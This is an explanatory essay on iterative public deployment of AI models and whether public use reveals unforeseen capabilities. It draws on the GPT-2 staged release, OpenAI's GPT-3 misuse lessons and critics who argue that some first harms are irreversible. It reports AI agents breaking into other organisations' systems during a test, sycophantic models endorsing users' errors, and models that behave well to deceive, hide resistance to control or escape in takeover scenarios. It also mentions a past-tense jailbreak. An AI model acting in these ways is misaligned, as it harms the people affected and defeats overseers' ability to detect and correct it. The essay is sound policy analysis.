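# Iterative public deployment as a way to discover unforeseen AI capabilities

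## What iterative deployment is and what it is meant to find

Iterative deployment is releasing AI systems in successive steps and using the lessons of each step to shape the next. Some AI developers defend it as a way to learn what a new model can do and what harm it causes, by observing what happens when large numbers of people try the model on their own problems.

Iterative deployment makes sense as a way to discover capabilities only because of how companies build AI models. Programmers of ordinary software write down what the program should do, but developers of a general-purpose AI model (one that can hold a conversation, translate, write code and answer exam questions) train it on huge quantities of data. Its abilities form during training, and the developers explore them afterwards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence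 with over 100 expert contributors, states that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model.

### Why developers do not fully know their own models

Part of the difficulty is predicting what a model will be able to do before it is trained. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that a model's general performance improves smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model), while particular skills can appear abruptly. Its clearest example is arithmetic in GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion reached 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, reached 80%. The paper compares this to weather forecasting,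 where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on any one day.

An unforeseen capability is something a model can do that its developer did not think to test for, or tested for and missed. For example, a developer can measure how well a finished model does addition, but only if someone thinks to test it.

Developers can easily overlook a capability, because a language model accepts any text on any subject. Ganguli and colleagues argue that even after training a model, its developers may be unaware of most of what it can do. They cite AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found inputs that made it discuss any topic they liked. The game appeared to have one purpose but gave players access to the full range of the underlying model. Nobody can write a complete list of tests for such a system. Small changes in wording also matter. Bengio and colleagues mention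 research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training.

Developers can miss an ability they tested for if their elicitation is poor, meaning the prompts, tools and effort used to bring out an ability that a model has. Users of GPT-3 discovered that the right prompt would make it reason through a problem step by step, which its developers had not known. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) concludes from this that no known evaluation can rule out such surprises. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR found that on certain tasks for AI agents (models that act through software tools), differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions did. A failed test therefore shows only that the model failed in that particular set-up.

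Pre-release testing covers all the checks developers make of a model's abilities and behaviour before the public can use it. It includes red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the model do harmful things. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low, particularly if the team had little time or access. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) accordingly treats any assessment made before release as provisional, and recommends that developers repeat it and update their precautions whenever significant information about a model's abilities emerges later.

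### An ability, a behaviour and a harm

Release can reveal new abilities, unwanted behaviours and unforeseen uses of known abilities. Suppose a company releases a model as a homework helper. A locksmith's apprentice discovers that, given a photograph of a key and told to work along it tooth by tooth, the model returns measurements good enough to cut a copy. This is a new ability, which nobody at the company had tried. Parents notice that the model tells discouraged pupils that their wrong answers are right. This is an unwanted behaviour, since the model can mark the answers correctly and does so when the pupil sounds cheerful. Then a fraudster has the model write a thousand polite letters in a school's name, asking for fees. The company knew that its model wrote good letters but had not foreseen this use, and the harm comes from what a person did with a known ability.

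The distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do is standard in the field. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) calls for separate tests of a model's capability to cause extreme harm and its propensity to do so. Bengio and colleagues describe a study that found a real counterpart to the flattering homework helper. Language models that researchers had trained further to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's mistaken beliefs, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests.

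Some findings, such as jailbreaks, don't fit neatly into one category. Developers use training, filters and monitoring to try to stop a released model from helping with harmful requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. When users find one, the developer usually learns that the model will do something it was supposed to refuse, but only sometimes discovers a capability it didn't know the model had.

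A company that reports having learned from a release may mean any of these things, and some support the case for release more strongly than others. A patient tester could have found the trick with the key. A large enough sample of realistic conversations would probably have revealed the flattery, even without the public's involvement. Fraud is harder to simulate in testing, since it depends on the fraudster's motives and on who opens the letters.

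### The ladder of exposure

How much a developer can learn, and how much can go wrong, depends on who has access to the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Four levels are enough for the argument about discovery.

| Rung | Who uses the model | What the developer can observe | Can it withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
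| Internal use | Its own staff and systems, before or without any release | In principle everything, if it keeps records and reads them | Yes |
| Vetted partners | Organisations or people it has selected | What partners report, plus their requests if it runs the model for them | Yes if it runs the model; otherwise it relies on the partner to honour an agreement |
| Public release with safeguards | Anyone who signs up or pays | Requests and answers, but not what users do with the answers | Yes, user by user or for everyone |
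| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the parameters, and anyone they pass them to | What users choose to publish or report | No |

Internal use is the stage that outsiders know least about. Leading companies have in-house systems that are more capable than anything they offer the public, and Bengio and colleagues note that policymakers and independent researchers can find out little about them. Few people use a model at this stage, though they may know it very well and have unusual access to it.

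Partners bring expertise that a developer lacks, but working with them can lead to leaks. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked after 12 days.

Public release greatly increases the number of people using a model. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems by early 2026. As long as the model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can update filters, monitor patterns of use, revoke access or shut the whole system down, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes. However, the developer sees only text, and a fraudster's letters look like ordinary letters. The detection lag is the time between the first harmful use or behaviour and the developer's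 learning of it. Withdrawing the model after that lag stops further use but does not repair the harm already done.

A developer that releases a model with open weights, meaning anyone can download its parameters, loses even that much control. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. The developer also loses sight of who is using the model and for what, and a repaired version helps only where people choose to install it. Websites that host the files can take them down, but copies survive elsewhere. Developers can still learn from an open release, since outside researchers can examine an open model far more thoroughly than one they reach through a company's website. But the developer has to wait for those researchers to report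 what they found, and people who strip out the safeguards for bad purposes have no reason to report anything.

Staged access means releasing a model first to staff, then to vetted partners, then to the public, with a decision at each step about whether to continue. Shevlane and colleagues describe it as widening exposure only as evidence of safety accumulates. It overlaps with iterative deployment, but a company can also deploy iteratively by releasing each new model straight to the public and applying the lessons to the next one.

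### The staged release of GPT-2

The practice began with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It turned out to have some ability to translate, summarise and answer questions, though nobody had trained it for those tasks. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, and published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model.

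OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company withheld the full GPT-2 model because people might use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. OpenAI listed misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media content and spam as possible malicious uses, and said there could be others it could not yet anticipate. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, and hoped mainly to gain time for discussion.

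The version of GPT-2 that OpenAI published in February had 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full size. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI revised its stance in May and began to speak of a "staged release". It released a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the full model's release to 5 November. Between releases, research groups at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin studied the larger versions that the public did not yet have.

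GPT-2 is an unusual example of staged release. OpenAI published the model's weights at each public step, so it could neither recall a version nor watch people use it. Instead, it limited the size of the model, releasing small versions first and larger ones later.

OpenAI reported its findings in November. Cornell's researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small gap between the last two as a reason to release the full model. The Middlebury group had trained copies further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing and obtained usable propaganda for all four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which was too low to rely on alone. Three months earlier, OpenAI had estimated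 that a working system would probably need at least 99.9%.

All of these results came from OpenAI's staff or its chosen partners, and a developer could have obtained them without releasing anything. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists uses that the public found for GPT-2: correcting grammar, writing poetry, answering medical questions and running games. One product, Deep TabNine, completed programmers' code after further training on about two million files. OpenAI's list of likely benefits, published in February, had not included programming.

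Solaiman and colleagues monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse but no sign that anyone had acted on it. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. The researchers acknowledged that this method would miss the most skilled groups, such as those working for governments. Because the model's weights were public, they had no better way to look for misuse, so their finding is weak evidence that none took place.

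Delaying release could also help only briefly. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had published larger models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the staged release as an attempt to gain time, and cautions that such a release may not reveal every possible use. OpenAI later reinterpreted the episode.

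### The claim and the objection

The GPT-2 report already contains the three aims that supporters claim for iterative deployment. The first is learning. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that findings from the smaller models would inform what OpenAI did with the larger ones. They also wanted to spread the benefits widely and to give society time to adapt, so that researchers could work on countermeasures and the public could get used to trusting what it reads a little less. A release may achieve one aim without the others, for example by doing a great deal of good while teaching its developer almost nothing. This report is about the first aim, and in particular whether public use reveals dangerous abilities in time that a developer would otherwise have missed.

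A bad surprise from GPT-2 would have meant more spam and fake news. Other abilities cause severe, irreversible damage the first time someone succeeds in using them for harm. Enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon, which Anderljung and colleagues give as an example of a sufficiently dangerous capability, could be one of these.

Proponents of iterative deployment claim that many people using a model for their own purposes will discover abilities its developer did not think to test, soon enough for the developer to act. Critics object that if an ability is dangerous the first time it is used, discovering it after release is too late.

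## The case for learning by public release

The fullest defence of iterative deployment comes from OpenAI and begins with a forecast of how AI will progress. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), the company says it used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans) arriving in a single jump. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems.

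Each forecast suggests a different way to prepare. If AGI arrives in a jump, developers can learn little from today's systems about the one that matters, and can only rehearse by treating weak systems as though they were dangerous. If progress is continuous, the next system will resemble the current one, and developers can make it safer by studying how the current one behaves in use. OpenAI says that in this "continuous world", deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI thinks the two forecasts also explain why people in the field disagreed about its release of ChatGPT in 2022, which looked like a setback for safety to those who expected a jump and a chance to learn to those who expected gradual progress.

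OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, argued for releasing weaker versions of AI before AGI. It said that ideas that seem right in theory often play out strangely in practice, and that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. A developer that released nothing until it had built AGI would get only one attempt at handling it. OpenAI wanted to minimise such "one shot to get it right" situations and to let people work out what they wanted from AI while the stakes were fairly low.

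Two months later OpenAI applied the same reasoning to testing. It had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training and before release, but its *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) maintains that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because no amount of research will predict every way people use or abuse a model. The company therefore planned to release each system, with safeguards, to a gradually widening group, and to adjust the safeguards in response to the misuse it saw.

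OpenAI has never argued that every model should go to the public. In 2023 it wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. It later listed some alternatives, which were to limit a model to trusted users, run it only in a constrained environment, or release things the AI had made without releasing the AI itself.

### What OpenAI had learned by 2022

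OpenAI's most concrete evidence is in its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). In June 2020 the company had begun to offer GPT-3 through an API, which lets other people's software send text to a model on OpenAI's servers and receive its answers. OpenAI worried mainly about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It also worried that people would write malware with Codex, its programming model. It built its rules and detection systems around those fears.

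Over the next two years OpenAI stopped hundreds of people or groups who were trying to misuse GPT-3, and their purposes were much more varied than it had expected. Some promoted dubious medical products through spam, and others acted out racist fantasies with the model. OpenAI had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse and had underestimated how common others would be.

OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once because earlier influence campaigns had relied on people writing long misleading articles. When it let a few customers try longer texts, it found that the limits had made little difference to how often people broke its rules. It came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading content were the greater risk.

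Use of the API also revealed weaknesses in the standard tests. Some were multiple-choice, whereas GPT-3 users asked for free text. Some covered only one narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations. The tests also tended to leave out erotic content, which OpenAI had found was associated with misuse. The company built new measures and filters and used them to clean its training data, so in this case lessons from one model were applied to later ones.

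These findings are good evidence that OpenAI had misjudged how people would misuse its model, but weaker evidence that public release reveals unforeseen capabilities. GPT-3 could write advertisements from the start, and OpenAI learned who wanted them and for what. It published no counts, so outsiders cannot tell how common each kind of misuse was or how much harm it did. The company also did not need to open the model to the whole public to learn these things, since it began with a private trial and kept a waiting list until it felt more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. OpenAI cautioned that its approach might not suit every developer or every AI system.

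### Altman's defence in 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the strategy at the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026. He was under pressure because OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on the New York Times, reports that Altman described the incidents as lessons in a learning process. He said that OpenAI practised iterative deployment and that facing reality was the only way it knew to make the technology safe.

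At the same event, Altman criticised the race between AI companies and said that "more caution, not less caution, is warranted", according to *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026). Two months earlier, he had told a reporter that things had gone better than people expected. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) quotes him as saying that the challenge grows as models become more capable, but that the tools for meeting it improve too.

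The break-in at Hugging Face is a poor example of learning from public release. METR investigated it in August 2026 and found that the agents were taking part in one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests. OpenAI did learn from contact with reality, as Altman said, but no member of the public was using the model when it happened. Anyone defending public release in particular has to show that ordinary users reveal things that a developer's staff and tests do not.

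### The argument in five premises

OpenAI's statements, taken together, contain an argument of roughly this form:

1. People can put a general-purpose model to more uses than any test team can try.
2. A large number of users with different aims will search those uses better than a test team.
3. Real stakes and real settings bring out things that a laboratory cannot reproduce.
4. Each release goes only a little further than the one before, so each surprise is affordable.
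5. What a developer learns from one model carries over to the next.

If all five hold, releasing models in steps is a good way to discover what they do and to make later models safer.

Nobody can try every use of a model. It is an empirical question whether the untried uses include anything important, and whether the public searches better than a team does. The public has the advantage of numbers. If a model does something harmful once in every million conversations, a team that holds 10,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while 100 million users with one conversation each will trigger it about 100 times. But a skilled team can look for the behaviour deliberately, and few users would know what to look for.

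The claim about real stakes is also empirical. Fraud is hard to imitate in a test, and other important properties of a model may depend on long use, the other software it connects to, or what users do with its answers. How well testers can imitate these conditions varies by risk and will change as their methods improve.

The premise about small steps combines a factual claim with a value judgement. Developers can try to measure how far one model exceeds the last, but whether a surprise is tolerable depends on which harms people will accept and who decides. In *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Altman draws the line at "catastrophic risks". Harm may not grow gradually even if ability does, because a small improvement can take a model from nearly being able to help with something terrible to being able to.

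OpenAI describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones, especially when developers change their training methods. Knowledge about people is the most likely to carry over, since fraudsters, for example, will want much the same things from the next model. Knowledge of a model's own behaviour may go out of date faster.

The argument also depends on users' discoveries reaching the developer soon enough to matter, which OpenAI tends to take for granted. A hundred million people may learn a great deal about a model without telling its developer.

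### Wildavsky on trial and error

The idea that people become safer by taking risks is much older than language models. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case for it in *Searching for Safety* (1988), a book about technologies such as nuclear power, drugs and chemicals. He argued against a rule he called "trial without error", under which nobody may introduce a new technology until they can show it will do no harm.

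Wildavsky thought this rule was self-defeating. People learn much of what they know about a technology's dangers by using it, so a society that demands proof of safety beforehand prevents itself from gathering the evidence. It also misses safety improvements it never learns were possible. Harm and benefit usually come from the same things. For example, a drug that cures most patients may injure a few, and banning it to protect those few leaves the others ill. The people harmed by a ban are hard to identify, because nobody can tell which patients an undeveloped drug would have saved.

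Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing particular dangers, from resilience, which means building the ability to cope with dangers when they appear, including those that nobody predicted. Anticipation works well when people know what is likely to go wrong and what to do about it. When they don't, they spend resources guarding against dangers they have only guessed at and have less left for the ones that arrive. He therefore favoured trial and error under great uncertainty, accepting small dangers to avoid larger ones.

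OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 fits this account well. The company had guarded against long propaganda articles, but most of the misuse it encountered was of other kinds. OpenAI says it treats safety as a science and learns from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". This is close to Wildavsky's view, although OpenAI does not cite him.

Wildavsky, however, had in mind many separate decision-makers, each trying something on a limited scale, so that one person's mistake would warn the rest. When an AI company releases a model, a single decision exposes users across the world to any flaw on the same day. The release is a small experiment in Wildavsky's sense only if the company limits the first group of users or the model can do little more than its predecessor. Trial and error also requires that people notice their errors and survive them. His argument gives no reason to expect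 that of every technology, so it supports releasing models whose failures are recoverable far more strongly than it supports releasing models in general.

### Support from people who fear a catastrophe

Some support for learning by release comes from people who want much tighter control of AI. Anderljung and colleagues argue that governments should set safety standards for the most capable models and consider requiring a licence to deploy them. Yet they concede that releasing models to subsets of users had been a key way to learn the outer limits of what the models can do. This concession supports release to limited groups at least as much as release to everyone.

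A more surprising argument for public release comes from the AI Futures Project, since a group that takes the loss of human control seriously might be expected to welcome every delay before a release. The group is best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, in which an AI automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, one whose goals are not those its developers intended. By the end of that year, the leaders of the company and the government defer to the successor, and in 2030 its descendant wipes out humanity.

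AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from mid-2026, tentatively concludes that nobody should delay public release without also slowing down development and internal use. At the time, Anthropic had been using Claude Mythos internally since 24 February and had not released it to the public. The US government had used export controls to delay another Anthropic model, Claude Fable, and had restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

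An AI takeover might begin when a company uses a new AI in its internal research, and that AI helps build a more capable one. The company then releases the more capable AI, which takes over if it has both the ability and the desire. If it does not, the company uses it to build the next one, and the cycle repeats. The takeover happens after a public release, but the AI used in internal research has already shaped the goals of the AI that takes over, so safety checks at release come after the decision that matters.

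The post gives several reasons to doubt that a company would stop at the last moment. An AI capable of taking over may also be capable of appearing safe in tests. It may outwit the people deciding whether to release it. Competitors and governments will want to use it because it is so useful. The AI may also escape, or somebody may steal it and release it.

Delaying release also has drawbacks, according to the post. While a company holds back its best model, its staff and perhaps a few officials know what AI can do, and everyone else judges by an older model. As this gap widens, society finds it harder to understand the technology and respond to it, and power becomes more concentrated. Delay also keeps the strongest models from outside safety researchers, who could study them and work with them, and from people who could use them to reason or coordinate better.

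A company could try to reduce these drawbacks by giving access only to selected researchers, policymakers and businesses. AI Futures Notes accepts that this would bring some of the benefits of full release but guesses, without offering evidence, that it would miss most of them, because full release does more to show what a model can do and to make the public aware of it. The guess is more convincing about public awareness, because a few partners with confidential access cannot inform everyone else. A small number of very good researchers, however, might discover a model's abilities quite well.

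The post concedes most to the case for delay when it discusses misuse. It says that delaying the release of the first models that pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce the danger in the short term. Over perhaps one to five years, the effect is unclear, because release teaches people about the risks and gives more defenders access to the same tools, but also gives attackers access. Over a longer period, the post argues that delay would be harmful, though it says the case is not conclusive. It adds that attackers probably have a greater advantage over defenders in biology than in computer security, but that a model can refuse dangerous biological requests without depriving defenders of much.

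It even describes a strategy that might handle misuse better than its own. A company could always keep its public releases behind the most advanced models, so that defenders with early access have a large lead over attackers. This would take discipline and a great deal of money. If the company later released a much stronger model all at once, society might be less prepared than if it had seen gradual improvement.

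The post describes faster AI research as plausibly the biggest drawback of release. Other developers can use a public model for their own research or train their models on its answers, which makes dangerous systems arrive sooner and shrinks the leading company's head start. The author guesses that the benefits still outweigh this drawback, but is "far from confident" about opposing policies that delay release.

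None of this endorses OpenAI's doctrine. OpenAI treats release as the way to learn from the current system and make the next one safe. The main concern in AI Futures Notes is what a company does with a model before anyone outside has seen it. For models that can almost automate AI research, the post favors public release before the company uses them in that research. A company that releases models promptly but relies on them internally for months beforehand meets OpenAI's standard but not the post's.

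### Whether OpenAI misdescribed its own caution

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI for several years, was one of the sharpest critics of the company's 2025 statement. He was also the first-named author of its 2022 lessons on misuse, so he did not oppose learning from release. He objected to how the statement used GPT-2. OpenAI presented its decision to hold that model back as an example of caution it had since outgrown, the kind people practise when they expect AGI to arrive in a jump.

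Brundage replied that the GPT-2 release was itself iterative deployment. According to Fortune (2025), he called it "100% consistent" with OpenAI's current philosophy, since the company released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He denied that the caution was excessive or that a belief in sudden progress had played any part. He granted that releasing GPT-2 all at once would probably have turned out fine, but said that this did not make it a responsible choice given what people knew in 2019.

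The historical record supports him. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because of the risk of misuse, a concern that doesn't depend on any view of how AGI will arrive. Six months after the announcement, OpenAI reported that other developers, including Hugging Face, had adopted similar staged releases, and it presented this as progress. The company also seems to have reconsidered its wording. The blogger TheZvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes the statement as describing a level of caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of the systems. The current text uses "outsized" instead and adds that OpenAI "initially" did not release the model. The new wording is milder, but GPT-2 is still the example of the approach that OpenAI has given up.

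Brundage was more concerned about the future than about the history. He feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which people would dismiss concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Two companies could both practise iterative deployment, but one might move to the next step only when it has evidence that the last step went well, while the other moves on unless somebody shows that disaster is close. The five premises do not settle which company is right, because they explain why release is informative but not how much a developer should know beforehand.

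Others who look back on GPT-2 put more weight on the risk of false alarms. Simon Willison quotes Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, on how hard it is to foresee the scale and severity of future harms. Clark warns against using imagined risks to justify current policy, particularly policy that gives governments powers they will be slow to return. His warning is a good reason to check predictions against experience. OpenAI did this before it published the full GPT-2 model, so the warning is a weaker reason to criticise how the company handled the release.

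Brundage's objection therefore doesn't weaken the case for learning by release, and arguably strengthens it. If GPT-2 was an early example of the method, the method has always included holding a model back while its developer learns more. TheZvi similarly accepts iterative deployment only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

### A doctrine that suits the company

OpenAI has concluded that releasing models is good for safety, but its critics suspect this conclusion is self-serving because the company earns money from releases. TheZvi observes that the release of ChatGPT had little to do with whether progress is continuous, and that its main effects were to set off a surge of spending on AI, bring OpenAI capital and attention, and help turn it into a product company.

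The financial interest is large. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds a stake worth at least 30 billion dollars according to 凤凰网, though Altman holds none. *‘Hard to imagine the AI industry without Jensen’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman expects the company to go public at some point. People inside OpenAI have seen the problem for years. Joshua Achiam (2023), a researcher there, disclosed in a series of posts about the company that he stood to gain financially, and recalled that in 2019 he had opposed any commercialisation of AI because of how the incentives might affect safety.

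In 2023, OpenAI cited its corporate structure as a safeguard against commercial pressure. It capped investors' returns, which it said was meant to remove the temptation to capture unlimited value and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". A nonprofit also governed the company and could override its commercial interests. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, so it can no longer cite that safeguard.

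OpenAI has also argued that safety and profit often align. Customers strongly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, although OpenAI had developed it for safety research rather than for sale. But the company acknowledged that the two will sometimes conflict. More powerful systems often take longer to evaluate, and a company that takes the time gives up immediate profit. Products that help customers may also harm everyone else, as when automated copywriting fills the internet with poor text.

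The premises about users, stakes and small steps are true or false regardless of whether the people stating them profit from releases. People who earn nothing from releases have reached similar conclusions. Wildavsky wrote decades before companies sold chatbots, and the AI Futures Project, which sells no models, argues for prompt release because it fears the companies that build them.

The conflict of interest matters more when a company applies the doctrine. OpenAI has promised to change course if the dangers of deployment come to outweigh the benefits, but concluding that they do would cost it revenue. This could lead even honest staff to find the evidence for stopping a little less persuasive than they otherwise would, and outsiders who see neither the usage records nor the internal tests cannot correct them. In November 2026 OpenAI said that it was bringing in researchers from the evaluation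 organisations METR and Apollo Research to assess its models. That lets outsiders see some of the evidence, although OpenAI joined the agreement behind such assessments voluntarily.

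## The objection that some first uses are already too late

Outside assessors may make a company's release decisions more trustworthy, but they do not remove a difficulty in the method itself, which is that people learn from using a model only after they have used it. If an ability is dangerous on first use, meaning that the first successful harmful use does severe and irreversible damage, the lesson comes too late to prevent that damage.

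The objection has four premises, and a defender of release can deny any of them:

1. *A developer that relies on public release to discover an ability discovers it through use.* This is true almost by definition, but the use need not be harmful. A biology student might notice that a model gives alarmingly good laboratory advice and report it.
2. *For some abilities, the first successful harmful use is catastrophic and irreversible.* A defender can reply that a model supplies only part of what an attacker needs, so other people still have a chance to stop the attack.
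3. *A model could have such an ability without its developer knowing.* A defender can reply that developers can test for the worst abilities, or can tell from a model's general level that it has none of them.
4. *The harmful use could come before anyone has noticed the ability and acted.* A defender can reply that harmless users greatly outnumber malicious ones and will usually find the ability first, or that safeguards will block the harmful attempt.

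If all four premises hold, public release is a bad way to discover these abilities. A developer may still have good reasons to release a model once it has ruled out the worst dangers by other means.

### Where the objection comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) contains an early and general version of this objection. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life from Earth, or to permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People learned to handle epidemics, earthquakes and poisonous foods by living through them many times, but with existential risks, Bostrom writes, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". He therefore calls for foresight and early preventive action, even when it has moral and economic costs.

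One of Bostrom's examples is the first test of an atomic bomb, when there was some concern that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people have to base decisions on what they know at the time. The test was bound to show whether the atmosphere would ignite, but if it had, nobody would have survived to use the result.

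The objection to learning by release applies to any first harm so large that no sensible person would accept it in exchange for the knowledge, even if it falls short of extinction. A virus that killed ten million people would be outside Bostrom's category, since humanity would recover and learn a lot, but the objection would still apply.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied similar reasoning to AI in 2022. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later edition of his essay, argues that developers must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, and he thinks that researchers with unlimited retries would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. He disagrees with defenders of iterative deployment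 about whether the lessons from weak systems will still hold for the first dangerous one.

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) starts from the usual engineering method of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Wentworth says this works well in most fields, and that if it works for AI, humanity will probably survive. He concludes that people who want to reduce the risk should study the cases in which it fails. This is advice about where to direct effort, not an estimate of how common those cases are.

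A sudden jump in ability could defeat trial and error, and so could an AI that behaves well to deceive people. Wentworth spends more time on ordinary failures. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors, and the customers' problems continue unseen. He thinks developers do something similar when they train a model on people's ratings of its answers. The training fixes some faults but also favours any that the raters overlook.

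Another of his examples challenges the hope that harmless users will discover a danger first. Someone asks a future model to design a cheap fusion generator to power a house. The design works, and the owner shares the plans online. Nobody thinks to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, although the model would have said yes. Thousands of owners could use the design without discovering the danger, and the first person to ask might be someone who wants a bomb.

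Robert Goodin's *No Moral Nukes* raised similar doubts about nuclear power in 1980. In *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulates risky technologies, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) list features that make environmental dangers hard to manage by trial and error. A trial may affect a huge area, even the whole planet. Some damage is irreversible or nearly so, such as pollution of groundwater that takes centuries to recover. Evidence can also arrive late, as it did with the pesticide DDT, where a persuasive case took about 25 years to build. And there may be too many possible sources of harm to monitor, since American businesses were using more than 60,000 chemicals.

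By this reasoning the United States should have suffered some catastrophes, and Morone and Woodhouse were surprised to find none. Even the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 gave people within fifty miles an average dose of less than 1% of a year's background radiation. The country may have been lucky, and some harm may have been slow to appear. Other countries fared worse. In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people. But Morone and Woodhouse also found that American regulators had required protections that limit damage, sometimes assumed the worst, and tested in advance where they could. The good record is therefore evidence that a society can manage such dangers, but only weak evidence that trial and error alone is enough.

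### When people can learn by trial

Together, these accounts suggest four conditions for learning safely by trial and error. Errors must be small, visible, quick to show and reversible.

A simple calculation shows how the conditions interact. The harm done before a developer corrects an error is roughly:

harm per use × harmful uses per day × days until the developer has noticed and fixed the error

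Suppose an error costs somebody 10 dollars each time and happens 1,000 times a day. If the developer takes 30 days to notice it and another 10 to fix it, the total is 400,000 dollars. Noticing it after one day would reduce the total to 110,000 dollars. Better monitoring helps a great deal with errors like this, but it can't prevent the harm from the first use. If that use killed a million people, even noticing within a minute would be too late.

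*Reversible Experiments*, a paper about nuclear energy, says a technology is reversible only if people can both stop it and undo its undesirable consequences. The paper concludes that burying highly radioactive waste deep underground is not reversible. Withdrawing a closed model stops its use but does not undo the consequences of earlier use.

### Four abilities compared

The conditions give different results for different abilities.

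| Ability | Is the harm small? | Is it visible? | Is it quick to show? | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering users | Usually, for each person | Often not, because users may like it | Often not | Mostly |
| Finding software flaws | Ranges from trivial to very large | Often only if someone looks for it | Depends on who finds the flaw first | Programmers can repair the flaw but cannot recover stolen secrets |
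| Helping to make a biological weapon | No | Perhaps only when people fall ill | No | No |
| Acting against the developer's control | Yes, if the model is weak | Not if the model hides it | Not if the model waits | Not if the model can prevent correction |

Flattery is a good candidate for discovery through public release. A person who acts on false reassurance about a medical symptom may suffer permanent harm, but no single flattering answer is a catastrophe for society, and the developer can retrain the model. The main difficulty is noticing the problem. Users may rate flattering answers highly, and a developer that trains on those ratings will make the flattery worse. To detect it, the developer needs evidence other than user satisfaction.

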